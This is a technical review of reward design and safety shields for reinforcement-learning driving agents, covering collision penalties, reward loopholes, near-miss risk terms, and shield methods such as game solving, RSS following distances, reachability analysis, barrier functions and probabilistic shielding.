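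An idleness penalty can make a deliberate crash worthwhile, as the penalty per step did in the *ROSARL* example. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with an obstacle that blocks the road. A human driver would wait as long as necessary. But if an agent loses 1 point for each second it waits and 100 points for a crash, which ends the episode, it does better by driving into the obstacle when it expects to wait more than 100 seconds.

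Some published rewards penalise a slow crash less than running out of time. In *From Imitation to Exploration* (2024), a crash loses the car 1 point plus its speed in metres per second, and a time-out loses it 10. On these two terms alone, a crash at 5 metres per second loses 6 points, so the car scores better by crashing than by waiting for the time-out. This is true of any crash below 9 metres per second.

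Both failures can occur in the same task. The agents in *Imagined Potential Games* (2024) move through simulated spaces that are not roads, including a hallway too narrow for two to pass. When the collision penalty was too high, an agent kept so far from the walls that it never entered the hallway. When the penalty was too low, the agent collided on purpose, because backing up to let others through reduced its reward more than a collision did. The researchers responded by guaranteeing a small positive reward at every step, so that an agent could no longer gain by ending the episode early.

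### Raising the penalty gradually

Knox and colleagues suggest raising the collision penalty as the agent improves. The designer first sets the true penalty from the crash rate that would be acceptable on real roads. Training starts with a much smaller penalty and increases it to the true value. Because the reduction is temporary, it does not change which policy is best at the end. Knox and colleagues also suggest starting from a policy that can already drive reasonably well.

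That was only a proposal, but researchers have since trained agents on similar schedules. In *Heterogeneous Self-Play for Realistic Highway Traffic Simulation* (2026), a variable ρ rises from 0 to 1 during training and rescales several parts of the reward, including these two:

collision and off-road penalties × (1 + (λ − 1)ρ)

progress reward × (1 − ρ)

The designer chooses λ, which must be above 1. If λ is 5, the penalties triple by the halfway point and the progress reward halves, so a crash cancels six times as much progress as at the start. Early on, the progress reward helps the agents learn to head for their goals. By the end it has disappeared, so they can no longer make up for a crash by covering more distance.

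Changing the size of rewards during training can also weaken the collision penalty relative to the bonus for reaching the goal. *CORAL* (2026) trains an urban driving agent in stages and raises the goal bonus from stage to stage, to 2.2 times its base value at stage 3. The collision penalty would have to grow at least as fast to keep its relative weight.

A penalty that rises faster than the agent's driving improves may also make the agent stop driving again. The self-adjusting penalty in constrained reinforcement learning carries this risk, because it rises fastest while the agent is crashing most. Knox and colleagues would set the penalty lowest at that stage.

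### Loopholes

An agent can drive badly and still earn a high reward without crashing. Knox and colleagues describe a common loophole in which an agent drives in circles, repeatedly collecting the reward for progress without reaching its goal. They found nothing so blatant in the driving papers, but one racing agent failed to take the best line round the track because its reward favoured the centre.

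Jaeger and colleagues found a stranger example in Roach. At a red light, Roach's desired speed is zero, so a stationary car earns the full speed reward. CARLA's lights stay red for a long time and green only briefly, and the agent sometimes learned to sit through the green light to wait for the next red one. In many training runs the agent eventually stopped doing this, but the final agents still slowed down as they approached green lights, apparently so that they would reach them on red. A larger collision penalty would not have helped, since waiting at the light is a good way to avoid collisions.

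Roach's speed term is *reward shaping*, extra reward that guides the agent towards good driving before it has achieved anything. Knox and colleagues found shaping terms in 13 of the 19 papers they reviewed. Shaping often fails in unusual situations. For instance, a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from an erratic driver.

There is a safe way to give hints. The designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds

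γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

to the reward at each step. An agent that drives in a circle returns to the potential it started from, so it cannot profit by going round repeatedly. This form of shaping leaves the best policy unchanged. Of the eight closely studied papers with shaping, none discussed this or any similar guarantee.

Jaeger and colleagues instead removed most of the hints. Their reward is the share of the route completed at each step, and violations such as speeding reduce it by a percentage. A route is worth only 100 points in total, so waiting at lights earns nothing. At 256 samples per update, this reward produced a driving score of 21, compared with 34 for Roach's reward, but at 1,024 it produced 38, compared with 2. The score reached 64 with even larger updates and 300 million training samples, about 30 times as many as earlier work had used. A hand-written planner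 scored 73 on the same routes, but it knew in advance which hazards would appear.

### Tuning by trial and error

Eight research teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards. All eight had trained an agent, watched how it drove, adjusted the reward and repeated this until they were satisfied. This procedure catches obvious loopholes, which may be why the published papers contained no disastrous ones. But it fits the reward to one learning algorithm, training length and set of traffic scenes, so the reward may work badly with others.

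The effect of changing a reward can depend heavily on the learning algorithm. In a small experiment in *Risk-Aware Reward Shaping of Reinforcement Learning Agents for Autonomous Driving*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) changed the reward in a simple racing game for three algorithms. They raised the penalty for risky driving at the edge of the track from 1 to 200, increased the reward for exploring and allowed longer episodes. Over 1,000 test episodes, the number of times the car left the track fell from 721 to 5 with one algorithm and from 771 to 769 with another. With the third, the car never left the track before or after the changes. Because they made all three changes at once, the results do not show how much the risk penalty contributed.

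The choice of test scenes matters just as much. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021), a flawed reward led the automated car to crash on a nearly empty road with two other cars. A designer who tests only in heavy traffic because it seems harder could miss a flaw like that. The researchers' program searched for scenes likely to reveal such flaws, and it led a simulated designer to better rewards than choosing scenes by difficulty or at random.

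A designer can check some properties of a reward before training. *Model Checking for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2024) represents the reward as a set of states with rules for moving between them, and uses verification software to search a model of the car for violations of the required properties. One property is that no reward may increase once the situation is unsafe, so the agent cannot earn back the safety penalty. If the reward violates a property, the software produces a counterexample for the designer to study.

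*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) describes another check, which measures how closely the reward's ranking of possible outcomes matches a person's. The result is only as reliable as the preferences that person states. In the parking study above, an optimiser chooses the penalties instead. This saves labour, but the choice still depends on how the optimiser measures good parking.

### The missing signal from near misses

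Agents do learn from penalties. *D'BEAST* (2026) compared simulated driving agents after changing their records of bad experiences. In a task with a pedestrian, the agent without those experiences reached its goal from 32 of 40 starting points. The agent that kept the experiences but not their penalties reached it from only 10. From one starting point, this agent hit a pedestrian, while the agent with the full record stopped. But in the simplest tasks, the agents performed almost equally well.

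A penalty for collisions alone gives a car that misses a cyclist by 10 centimetres the same score as one that leaves 2 metres. Abouelazm and colleagues criticise this in their 2024 review, along with the practice of penalising a slow bump as heavily as hitting a pedestrian at speed. Some designers account for severity by multiplying the penalty by the squared speed plus 0.5. A crash at 10 metres per second then incurs 67 times the penalty of one at 1 metre per second, but a near miss still incurs none.

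To penalise near misses, designers usually measure the time to collision or the headway, which is the time the car would take to reach the current position of the car ahead. A car 2 metres behind another at the same speed has a dangerously short headway, but its time to collision is infinite because the gap is not closing. The review still favours time to collision, because a low value nearly always requires immediate action, while a short headway often does not.

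The size of these terms varies widely. *Efficient and Generalized end-to-end Autonomous Driving System* subtracts 200 points for each step in which the time to collision is below a threshold, the same penalty as for a crash. *Beyond Policy Support* (2026) uses milder terms. It scores driving in 3.2-second stretches and multiplies the reward for progress by several factors. One factor depends on the time to collision and can cut the reward to a tenth. Near-critical situations bring extra penalties, and a collision replaces the score for the whole stretch with −5.

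### A reward that measures risk

*Balancing Progress and Safety*, by Abouelazm and colleagues, has one of the most detailed near-miss terms. At every step, the term lowers the reward by the highest risk value among nearby vehicles and obstacles. This risk has the same weight as progress. Waiting too long ends the episode without a penalty, so the agent has no reason to crash to avoid a time-out.

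Half of the risk depends on fixed clearances of 2 metres lengthwise and half a metre sideways. The other half depends on how the vehicles are moving. For a car ahead in the same lane, the desired clearance comes from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of worst-case distance formulas. The calculation assumes that the agent accelerates at 6 m/s² for 0.3 seconds and then brakes at only 4 m/s², while the leader brakes at 8 m/s². If the agent is travelling at 6 metres per second and the leader at 4, the agent needs 2.1 metres for the reaction and 7.6 metres to stop, and the leader needs 1 metre to stop. The desired clearance is therefore

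2.1 + 7.6 − 1.0 = 8.7 metres

The risk falls smoothly as the gap grows. Based on lengthwise distance alone, it is 1 when the cars touch, about 0.78 at half the desired clearance and 0.06 at the full clearance. For vehicles on crossing paths, the moving half uses the time to collision instead, and starts to rise when that time drops below 7 seconds.

The researchers tested the reward in CARLA at three junctions without traffic lights, none of which the agent had trained on. They compared it with a version that lacked the risk term. Traffic density is the number of vehicles and obstacles as a share of the maximum.

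| Traffic density | Collisions without / with risk term | Left the road without / with | Reached the goal without / with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 35.5% / 19.6% | 0.2% / 7.3% | 64.0% / 73.1% |
| 0.75 | 53.9% / 30.5% | 0.1% / 8.9% | 45.5% / 60.6% |
| 1.0 | 62.7% / 38.8% | 0.0% / 12.8% | 36.3% / 48.4% |

Abouelazm and colleagues report a 21% average reduction in collisions. That figure matches the average drop in percentage points, while the reduction relative to the original rates is about 40%. If driving off the road also counts as a failure, the average drop shrinks by nearly half, to 11.5 percentage points. The agent probably avoided traffic by steering off the road, since the lane-keeping term has much less weight than the risk term. The researchers describe the extra road departures as a necessary trade-off.

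Even with the risk term, between a fifth and two-fifths of trips ended in a collision, at average speeds of about 3 metres per second. The results are good evidence that a near-miss signal helps an agent learn, but the trained agent is still far too unsafe for a road.

The risk term is also the kind of reward shaping that Knox and colleagues warn about. Their examples include a reward for keeping away from other vehicles, because distance is a means to safe driving and overemphasizing it can harm the rest of the trip. The road departures are consistent with that warning. However, shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged cannot create a safety margin that the best policy lacks.

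### Can a larger penalty create a safety margin?

*Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (Hao, 2026) tested this directly, though with a simulated robot arm instead of a car. The arm has to reach a target without touching two pillars. It isn't told their size or current position, so it must learn from the reward where they usually stand. The arm loses 0.05 points for every step it takes and another 0.2 for each step inside a pillar.

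A collision penalty is the same whether a robot arm clears a pillar by 1 millimetre or 10 centimetres, while the penalty for each step favours the shortest path. The best policy therefore moves the arm as close to the pillar as it can without touching it. Hao's trained arms left an average gap of 9.6 millimetres. They avoided collisions on most attempts with pillars of the size used in training, but with pillars of nearly twice the radius they reached the target safely only 9.5% of the time.

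Hao then retrained the arms with collision penalties 25 and 50 times larger and compared them with arms that kept the original penalty but also lost points for coming within 80 millimetres of a pillar.

| Reward | Average gap | Safe success with the largest pillars | Training runs with at least 50% safe success there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original penalty | 9.6 mm | 9.5% | 1 of 30 |
| Penalty 25 times larger | 9.9 mm | 8.8% | 1 of 10 |
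| Penalty 50 times larger | 17.3 mm | 18.0% | 2 of 10 |
| Original penalty plus proximity terms | 47.9 mm | 89.4% | 30 of 30 |

The 25-fold increase made almost no difference to the gap. The 50-fold increase widened it, but not reliably. Only three of ten training runs left more than 20 millimetres. The 50-fold increase also reduced collisions from 6.5% to 1.0% in the conditions the arm had trained for, with pillars of the original size. Hao tried only these two larger penalties in full and does not rule out that an even larger one would work.

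The wider gap made the arm less efficient by lengthening its path about 19%, and over-cautious shields also reduce efficiency. The gap is fixed, because an arm that cannot detect the pillar's size cannot leave more room for a bigger one. A car with working sensors can detect a lorry's size and adjust, so the arm's numbers do not apply to road driving. But a car trained only with a collision penalty has the same incentive to pass as close as it can, which also leaves it little room for error if the lorry is wider or closer than its sensors indicate.

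## How does a shield decide which actions to block?

A shield blocks an action if, according to its safety model, the action could lead to a state from which the car no longer has a guaranteed way to avoid a crash. The first shields for reinforcement learning found such states by searching every possible future in a small model. Real traffic has too many possible futures to search, so driving shields usually rely on formulas or approximations.

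### A game against the traffic

Alshiekh and colleagues build a shield from two inputs. The first is a safety rule in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events, such as "the gap is always above zero". Software translates the rule into an automaton, a set of states and transitions that tracks whether the rule still holds. The second input is the safety model, another automaton, which lists everything that could happen after each action, without probabilities. It can be much less detailed than the simulator the agent trains in, as long as it includes everything that could really happen.

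The algorithm combines the model and the rule into a game. In each round, the traffic makes any move that the model permits, and the car chooses an action. The car wins if it never breaks the rule. The *winning region*, which is the safe set of this model, contains the states from which the car can win whatever the traffic does.

A toy road shows how the algorithm finds them. Suppose that the road consists of cells. At each step the car changes its speed by at most one cell per step and then moves that many cells, while the car ahead either moves one cell or stays where it is. A state consists of the car's speed and the number of free cells in front of it. The algorithm works backwards from the crashes:

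1. It marks every crash as lost.
2. It marks every state in which each possible action could lead to a lost state. At speed 3 with one free cell, the car can slow only to speed 2, which takes it into the car ahead if that car stays put.
3. It repeats step 2 until it finds no new lost states. At speed 3 with two free cells, braking avoids an immediate crash but leaves the car at speed 2 with no free cells. The first pass marked that state as lost, so the second pass marks this one too.

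The unmarked states are the safe set. The car needs no free cells at speed 1, one at speed 2, three at speed 3 and six at speed 4.

The shield then allows an action only if every state that could follow it is in the safe set. At speed 3 with eight free cells, accelerating could leave the car at speed 4 with four free cells when it needs six, so the shield blocks that action. Holding speed leaves at least five free cells, which is enough. If the car has only five free cells at speed 3, holding speed could leave two, which is too few, so the car has to brake.

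Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate the method with a water tank that holds 100 litres, a small example whose game still has 602 states. Up to 2 litres flow in each second while the valve is open, and once opened, the valve must stay open for at least three seconds. To prevent an overflow, the shield therefore stops the valve from being opened when the tank holds more than 93 litres.

Each quantity added to the model multiplies the number of states. If a gap and two speeds can each take 100 values, there are a million combinations, and the gap and speed of one more car raise that to ten billion. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) use a shield that analyses only the states the agent could reach soon, while the agent is on its way to its next decision, instead of analysing every state in advance. They tested it on the computer game Snake.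 The method has no upper limit on computing time, so they recommend it only where the agent can wait for the answer, which a car at speed usually can't.

Shields of this kind have reached driving simulators only recently. The thesis *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) uses the CARLA simulator to test shields that tolerate delayed observations. Several earlier driving studies had already blocked or changed unsafe actions in high-fidelity simulators (surveyed in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022). The thesis's claim to be the first use of shielding for collision avoidance in a realistic driving simulator is therefore true only if shielding is defined narrowly.

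### Why the shield works, and why it blocks no more than it must

A shielded car that starts in the safe set never crashes. Every state in the set has at least one action that leads only to states in the set, since otherwise the algorithm would have marked it as lost. The shield can therefore always allow at least one action, and any action it allows keeps the car in the safe set. The same argument applies at every later step, and the safe set contains no crash states.

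Alshiekh and colleagues also prove *minimal interference*, meaning that the shield blocks only what it has to. It blocks an action only if, in the model, the traffic then has a series of moves that can force a crash. On a road where every move in the model has a probability above zero, that action carries a real risk of a crash. Such a road fits the model, so any shield that guarantees safety on every road that fits the model must block the action.

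Neither proof covers traffic that does something outside the model. The algorithm counts such a move as a win for the car, because no strategy can prepare for moves that the model doesn't contain. If the model includes wildly unlikely moves, the shield blocks too many actions, even though it still blocks no more than the model requires.

### A formula for the safe following distance

When one car follows another in a single lane, a formula can replace the search. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) derives one as part of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, the set of rules that Abouelazm and colleagues later used in their risk term.

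The gap is safe if the cars don't collide even in the worst case that the model allows:

required gap = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − u² / 2B

Here v is the following car's speed, u the lead car's speed and ρ the response time. In the worst case, the lead car brakes at its maximum rate, B, while the following car accelerates at rate a throughout the response time and then brakes at b, the rate it can guarantee, until it stops. If the result is negative, the required gap is zero.

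Suppose that the car is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) behind one travelling at 15. The response time is 0.5 seconds, a is 2 m/s², b is 4 and B is 8:

- During the response time, the car covers 20 × 0.5 + ½ × 2 × 0.5² = 10.25 metres and reaches 21 metres per second.
- It then needs 21² / 8 = 55.1 metres to stop.
- The lead car needs 15² / 16 = 14.1 metres to stop.

The required gap is 10.25 + 55.1 − 14.1, or about 51.3 metres. If the worst case happens at exactly this distance, the cars stop bumper to bumper.

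While the gap is larger than this, the rule restricts nothing. Once it is smaller, the car must carry out what Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call the *proper response*. For the first half-second, the rule blocks only accelerations above 2 m/s², because the formula has already allowed for anything gentler. From then until the gap is safe again, it blocks everything except braking at 4 m/s² or more. If the car has stopped, it may not set off.

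The intervention can be brief. Suppose the lead car keeps driving at 15 m/s and the agent accelerates at 2 m/s² for the whole response time. The gap shrinks to 48.6 metres, and then the shield makes the agent's car brake at 4 m/s². About half a second later, the car has slowed to 19 m/s and the gap is 46 metres. That gap is long enough at the lower speed, so the agent regains control.

The proof is again by induction. A car can hit the one ahead only after the gap has become unsafe, and the proper response prevents a collision from that moment until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally verifies the rule for cars travelling in the same direction and for cars approaching each other in one lane. In the second case both cars have to stop, so the minimum safe gap is the sum of their stopping distances. If each were travelling at 20 metres per second,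 with the same response time, acceleration and braking as above, that gap would be about 131 metres.

The required gap depends heavily on the assumptions. For the original example, it changes as follows:

| Assumption changed | Required gap |
|---|---|
| None | 51.3 m |
| Response time of 1 second instead of 0.5 | 67.4 m |
| Own guaranteed braking of 6 m/s² instead of 4 | 32.9 m |
| Lead car's maximum braking of 6 m/s² instead of 8 | 46.6 m |
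| Lead car can stop instantly | 65.4 m |

The last row treats every car ahead as if it were standing still. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject that assumption because traffic could not flow normally under it. But the proof fails if a lead car brakes harder than the chosen maximum braking rate, so they want regulators to decide which values are reasonable.

In traffic with many cars, the shield can apply the rule to each car separately and obey the strictest limit on acceleration. The computation then grows in proportion to the number of cars, whereas the size of the game grows exponentially.

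### Masking, replacement and projection

Once a shield can identify safe actions, it can enforce them in three ways. Krasowski and colleagues define all three with a check φ(s, a), which equals 1 if the shield has verified that action a is safe in state s, and 0 otherwise. The check may reject a safe action, but it must never accept an unsafe one.

**Action masking** sets the probability of every unverified action to zero and scales up the rest so that they add up to 1:

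new probability of a = φ(s, a) × π(a | s) / (sum of π over all verified actions)

Here π(a | s) is the policy's original probability of choosing action a in state s. If the policy would accelerate with probability 0.6, hold speed with 0.3 and brake with 0.1, and the shield blocks accelerating, the new probabilities are 0.75 for holding speed and 0.25 for braking. The shield has to check every action before the agent chooses one, which is impossible when there are infinitely many actions.

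For continuous actions, Krasowski and colleagues propose scaling the agent's range of actions down to the range verified as safe. If the agent can choose accelerations between −4 and 4 m/s² but only −2 to 2 is safe, the shield halves every choice. Their version requires both ranges to have the same centre, which rarely suits a car that must brake, since its safe actions are all at one end of the full range.

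**Action replacement** checks only the action that the agent proposes:

executed action = a if φ(s, a) = 1, otherwise ψ(s)

The replacement ψ(s) can be a random verified action or a fallback action such as full braking. A fallback is the only practical choice if the shield has no time to compute the full set of safe actions. Alshiekh and colleagues also suggest that the agent could rank several actions and the shield could take the first safe one, which keeps the car closer to the agent's policy.

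**Action projection** looks for the verified action closest to the proposed one:

executed action = the â that minimises distance(a, â), subject to φ(s, â) = 1

This requires solving an optimisation problem while the car is driving. It also requires a sensible measure of distance between actions, which may not exist for choices such as "turn left" and "wait".

In the car-following example, suppose the car can brake at up to 8 m/s² and the gap has been too small for longer than the response time. The safe accelerations then run from −8 to −4 m/s². If the agent proposes +1 m/s², projection changes it to −4, while replacement with full braking changes it to −8. Projection changes the agent's plan less but leaves the car at the limit of what is safe under the model. The three methods also affect training differently, because they change which actions the agent gets to try.

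### Checking a car that moves continuously

A real car's speed and position vary continuously, so a shield can't list all its states. Krasowski (2024), in *Guaranteeing Complex Safety Specifications for Autonomous Vehicles via Reinforcement Learning*, distinguishes two ways to verify such a car. Offline verification checks the finished policy in every possible traffic situation, and must be repeated whenever training changes the policy. Online verification checks possible actions in the current situation as the car drives. Shields for continuous driving mostly use online verification, with one of three methods.

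**Reachability analysis** calculates every state the car and the traffic could reach after an action. Suppose the car is travelling at 20 m/s, 12 metres behind a car travelling at 15 m/s, and the agent proposes braking at 4 m/s². The model allows for a braking error of up to 0.5 m/s² either way, and the lead car may do anything from braking at 8 m/s² to accelerating at 2 m/s². After one second, the agent's car has moved between 17.75 and 18.25 metres and the lead car between 11 and 16 metres. The gap is between 4.75 and 10.25 metres, so the cars have not crashed yet.

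But in the worst case, a collision is already unavoidable, because the car is still travelling at 16.5 metres per second and needs about 39 metres to stop, while the lead car needs only 3. The calculation must therefore continue until every possible state is one that engineers have already proved safe, such as standing still at a safe distance.

The method requires limits on every disturbance and on what other road users can do. The amount of computation it needs depends on how it represents the reachable states. Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs analysis can handle regions of any shape, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe the state, and Krasowski and colleagues report that it becomes infeasible with more than four. Two cars in one lane need three variables, and a third car raises that to five. Set-based methods use simpler shapes, such as boxes or zonotopes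 (symmetrical shapes with flat sides). For most of these shapes the computation grows only polynomially, so set-based methods can handle larger problems. But the shapes have to enclose every reachable state, and any extra space inside them makes the shield more cautious.

**Control barrier functions** replace the prediction with a condition on the current moment. Engineers choose a function h of the state that is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. The shield then requires

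rate of change of h ≥ −k × h

for some positive number k. Far from the edge, h may fall quickly. At the edge it may not fall at all, so the car can't leave the safe set.

For car-following, one could try h = gap − 2v, which asks for a two-second gap. The gap changes at rate u − v, so the condition limits the car's acceleration to

(u − v + kh) / 2

With k = 0.5 and speeds of 20 and 15 metres per second, the limit is 2.5 m/s² at a gap of 60 metres, 0 at 50 metres and −2.5 at 40 metres, so the shield makes the car brake gradually as it gets closer.

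If the action affects the car's motion linearly, the shield can quickly find the nearest permitted action by solving a standard problem called a quadratic program. Finding a valid h is harder, especially with moving obstacles, and the computation needed to construct one can grow exponentially with the size of the system. The function in the example isn't valid for a car that can guarantee only 4 m/s² of braking, because the condition requires 7.5 m/s² if the lead car has slowed to 5 m/s when the gap reaches 40 metres.

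With **predictive control**, an optimiser looks for a safe plan before the car carries out each action. The plan is a sequence of actions that keeps the car safe and brings it, within a fixed number of steps, into a *terminal set*, where a known controller can keep it safe indefinitely. If the agent's proposed action can start such a plan, the shield allows it. Otherwise, the optimiser picks the nearest action that can. If the optimiser finds no plan at the next step, the car carries out the rest of the previous plan, which still ends in the terminal set.

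This requires a model that predicts well several steps ahead, a terminal set and enough computing power to solve the problem at every step. For fast systems, versions that allow for disturbances often work only with linear models. Traffic is also a problem because a stretch of road that is safe to stop on now may not be safe in five seconds. Krasowski and colleagues knew of no straightforward way to include moving obstacles while keeping the guarantee.

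A simpler variant, *model predictive shielding*, tests one fixed backup policy, such as braking in lane. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) describes it as switching to the backup whenever the shield cannot certify that the car could recover from the agent's action. Testing one plan takes less computation than searching for the best one, but it blocks actions that the car could have recovered from in another way, such as by changing lanes.

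### Shields that accept some risk

A shield that blocks every action with any chance of a crash may leave a car in traffic with hardly any options. *Probabilistic shields* instead block actions whose risk exceeds a threshold. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, define the risk of an action as

risk(s, a) = sum over next states s′ of P(s′ | s, a) × r(s′)

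Here P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of reaching s′, and r(s′) is the lowest crash probability that any policy could achieve from there. The risk of an action is therefore the probability of a crash if the car drives as safely as possible afterwards.

Suppose a car wants to pull out in front of an approaching driver. The driver slows down with probability 0.9, in which case the crash risk is 1%. Otherwise it is 30%. The overall risk of pulling out is therefore 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 3.9%. A shield with a 5% threshold, the value in one of Pranger and Könighofer's code examples, allows the car to pull out, but a shield with a 2% threshold makes it wait.

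When no action meets the threshold, their shield allows the least risky one. Könighofer and colleagues' Snake shield avoids this problem by comparing each action with the safest one available, so at least one always passes. Pranger and Könighofer's software calculates all the risks once before training and stores them, but the user still has to write the safety model. The user can get a worst-case guarantee by replacing the probabilities for other road users with an opponent, as in the original game.

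A shield that limits the risk of each action can still allow a high risk over the whole trip. If a car makes 100 decisions and each adds a 1% chance of a crash, a shield with a 1% threshold allows them all, yet the car crashes on 63% of trips. A shield could instead limit the total risk of the trip, but *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that no such shield can always keep within that limit and also never interfere with a sufficiently safe policy.

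Their proof is easy to apply to driving. Suppose that on each trip a car meets either a lorry or a cyclist, with equal probability. It can wait, which is safe, or squeeze past, which causes a crash 2% of the time. The budget is a 1% chance of a crash per trip. A policy that squeezes past only lorries or only cyclists has a 1% risk, which is within the budget, but one that squeezes past both has a 2% risk, which exceeds it.

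When the car meets a lorry, the shield has no information about how the policy would have treated a cyclist. Blocking the agent from squeezing past interferes with a policy that was within the budget, but allowing it for lorries and, by the same reasoning, for cyclists lets through the policy that exceeds the budget.

Heck and colleagues offer several compromises. Their *optimistic shield* assumes that the policy would have acted as safely as possible in the situations that didn't arise. It never blocks a policy within the budget, but it allows some that exceed it. Their *pessimistic shield* assumes the worst about those situations. It always stays within the budget, but in their experiments it permitted the same actions as a shield that allows no avoidable risk.

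A *saturated shield* fixes in advance which actions are allowed. For example, it might let the car squeeze past lorries but never cyclists. It stays within the budget, but allowing any further policy would exceed it. Heck and colleagues build towards such shields from records of what an agent tried to do. They add one recorded choice at a time and keep it only if the worst policy that the shield would then allow is still within the budget. The order matters because a useless risk added early can use up the budget needed for a useful one. The method can also need very many records.

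Which actions a probabilistic shield blocks also depends on how far ahead it calculates. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) varied this distance, called the horizon, in five small simulated tasks, none involving cars. In one, the agent chose between a safe road and a riskier but more rewarding one, both 100 steps long. With a horizon of 75 steps or fewer, the trained agent had a 40.1% chance of ending up in an unsafe state. With 100 steps or more, the chance was zero, but the average reward fell from 9.57 to 5.12. In another task, where the agent had to visit checkpoints near a gravity well, lengthening the horizon from 6 to 200 steps cut the chance of an unsafe run from 47.1% to 1.5%, but the reward fell from 24.61 to 1.24.

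### Learning the shield from data

All these risk calculations need probabilities, which engineers seldom know for traffic. Brorholt and colleagues' shield estimates them while the agent trains. Engineers specify the possible outcomes of each action, and the algorithm counts how often each outcome occurs. It uses the counts to calculate a range for each probability, then uses those ranges to calculate the highest and lowest plausible risk of each action.

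Suppose an action's risk is between 10% and 30%, and the threshold is 20%. A *robust* shield uses the upper figure and blocks the action, while an *optimistic* one uses the lower figure and allows it. As the agent gathers data, the ranges narrow and the two shields come to block the same actions.

That can take a lot of data. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, gives a margin of about 14 percentage points after 100 tries, at 95% confidence. An action that has never gone wrong in 100 tries could still have a failure risk of about 14%. A robust shield with a 5% threshold would need about 740 tries without a failure before it allowed the action, and more if the confidence level has to hold for many probabilities at once.

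A robust shield can also prevent the agent from collecting the data that would show an action to be safe. Brorholt and colleagues therefore let the agent ignore the shield on 5% of steps and choose at random from all actions. This improves the estimates but removes any guarantee of safety during training. Robust shields also did not always produce safer agents. In an aircraft task, the robust shield could keep the agent on a mediocre route it had already explored, because uncertainty about other routes made them look riskier.

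Other researchers learn the safe set. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) estimates it from data and replaces the current estimate only when a new one passes a certification test. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) trains a neural network to predict whether the agent will stay safe over the next several steps. The network acts much like a barrier function, and a filter changes each unsafe action as little as possible. This avoids finding h by hand, but if the network is wrong, an unsafe action can get through.

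In *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots*, a learned model ranks the possible actions, and a shield outside the learned system, designed for the particular robot, has to approve them. If the ranking is wrong, the robot may do its task badly, but the shield's check doesn't depend on the ranking.

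## Does a shielded agent learn faster than a penalised one?

In small simulations, shielded agents have usually learned at least as fast as unshielded ones, with few or no crashes. This is weaker evidence against collision penalties than it seems, because the shields contained information about danger that the unshielded agents had to discover by crashing, and researchers rarely tuned the penalties. How fast a shielded agent learns also depends on what it records when the shield overrides its action, and a poor choice can cancel the advantage.

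### How a shield changes exploration

A shield leaves the agent fewer actions to try. If a car has 11 pedal settings and the shield allows four, the agent only has to compare those four. Krasowski and colleagues give this as one reason shielded agents can learn faster.

A shield also makes episodes longer, because a crash usually ends one. Suppose an untrained agent has a 2% chance of crashing at each step, and the road has a junction 200 steps from the start. Its episodes last about 50 steps on average, and fewer than 2% of them reach the junction. In 50,000 steps, the agent reaches the junction about 18 times. In the same number of steps, a shielded agent that completes every 500-step episode reaches it 100 times.

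A shielded agent never learns what happens after an unsafe action. Krasowski and colleagues note that an unshielded agent may know more about how its vehicle behaves because it has tried unsafe actions. A strict shield can also limit how well the agent eventually performs its task. In one of Brorholt and colleagues' 2026 experiments, a shield that looked further ahead removed all the risk but nearly halved the reward.

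The way a shield corrects actions affects which actions the agent practises. Suppose an untrained agent picks accelerations evenly between −8 and +2 m/s², and only −8 to −4 is safe. The shield corrects 60% of its choices. Projection changes all of these to −4, while replacement with full braking changes them all to −8. Either way, the agent gets much more experience of one safe action than of the others. If the shield instead replaces each unsafe choice with a random safe one, the agent practises the whole safe range evenly but has less control over what it tries.

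Krasowski and colleagues saw another drawback of projection in their experiments. An action at the edge of the safe range often leaves the agent with a smaller safe range at the next step, so after a few unsafe proposals in a row, it may have almost no choice left.

### What the agent records when the shield overrules it

After each step, the agent stores the state, the action, the reward and the next state, and learns from these records. When the shield changes an action, the designer has to decide which action goes into the record. Krasowski and colleagues distinguish four options. Suppose the agent proposes accelerating at 2 m/s², the shield brakes at 4 m/s² instead, the step earns 0.3 points and the intervention penalty is 1 point:

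| Option | Recorded action | Recorded reward |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed action | +2 | 0.3 |
| Proposed action plus intervention penalty | +2 | −0.7 |
| Executed action | −4 | 0.3 |
| Both | +2, and separately −4 | −0.7, and separately 0.3 |

In every case, the next state is the one that really followed.

If the agent learns from the **proposed action** alone, it learns as if accelerating had made the car brake. This is true while the shield is on, but it gives the agent little reason to propose anything safe. Suppose braking is the only safe action, and the agent can expect 20 points after it. The car brakes whether the agent proposes accelerating, holding its speed or braking, so all three proposals are worth 20 points and the agent may keep making any of them.

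An **intervention penalty** breaks the tie. With a penalty of 1 point, accelerating and holding speed are worth 19 points and braking is still worth 20. A penalty of 0.01 would put the actions in the same order, although an agent might take a long time to learn such a small difference. An intervention penalty can be small because the shield has already removed everything the agent could gain by taking a risk, whereas a collision penalty has to outweigh that gain.

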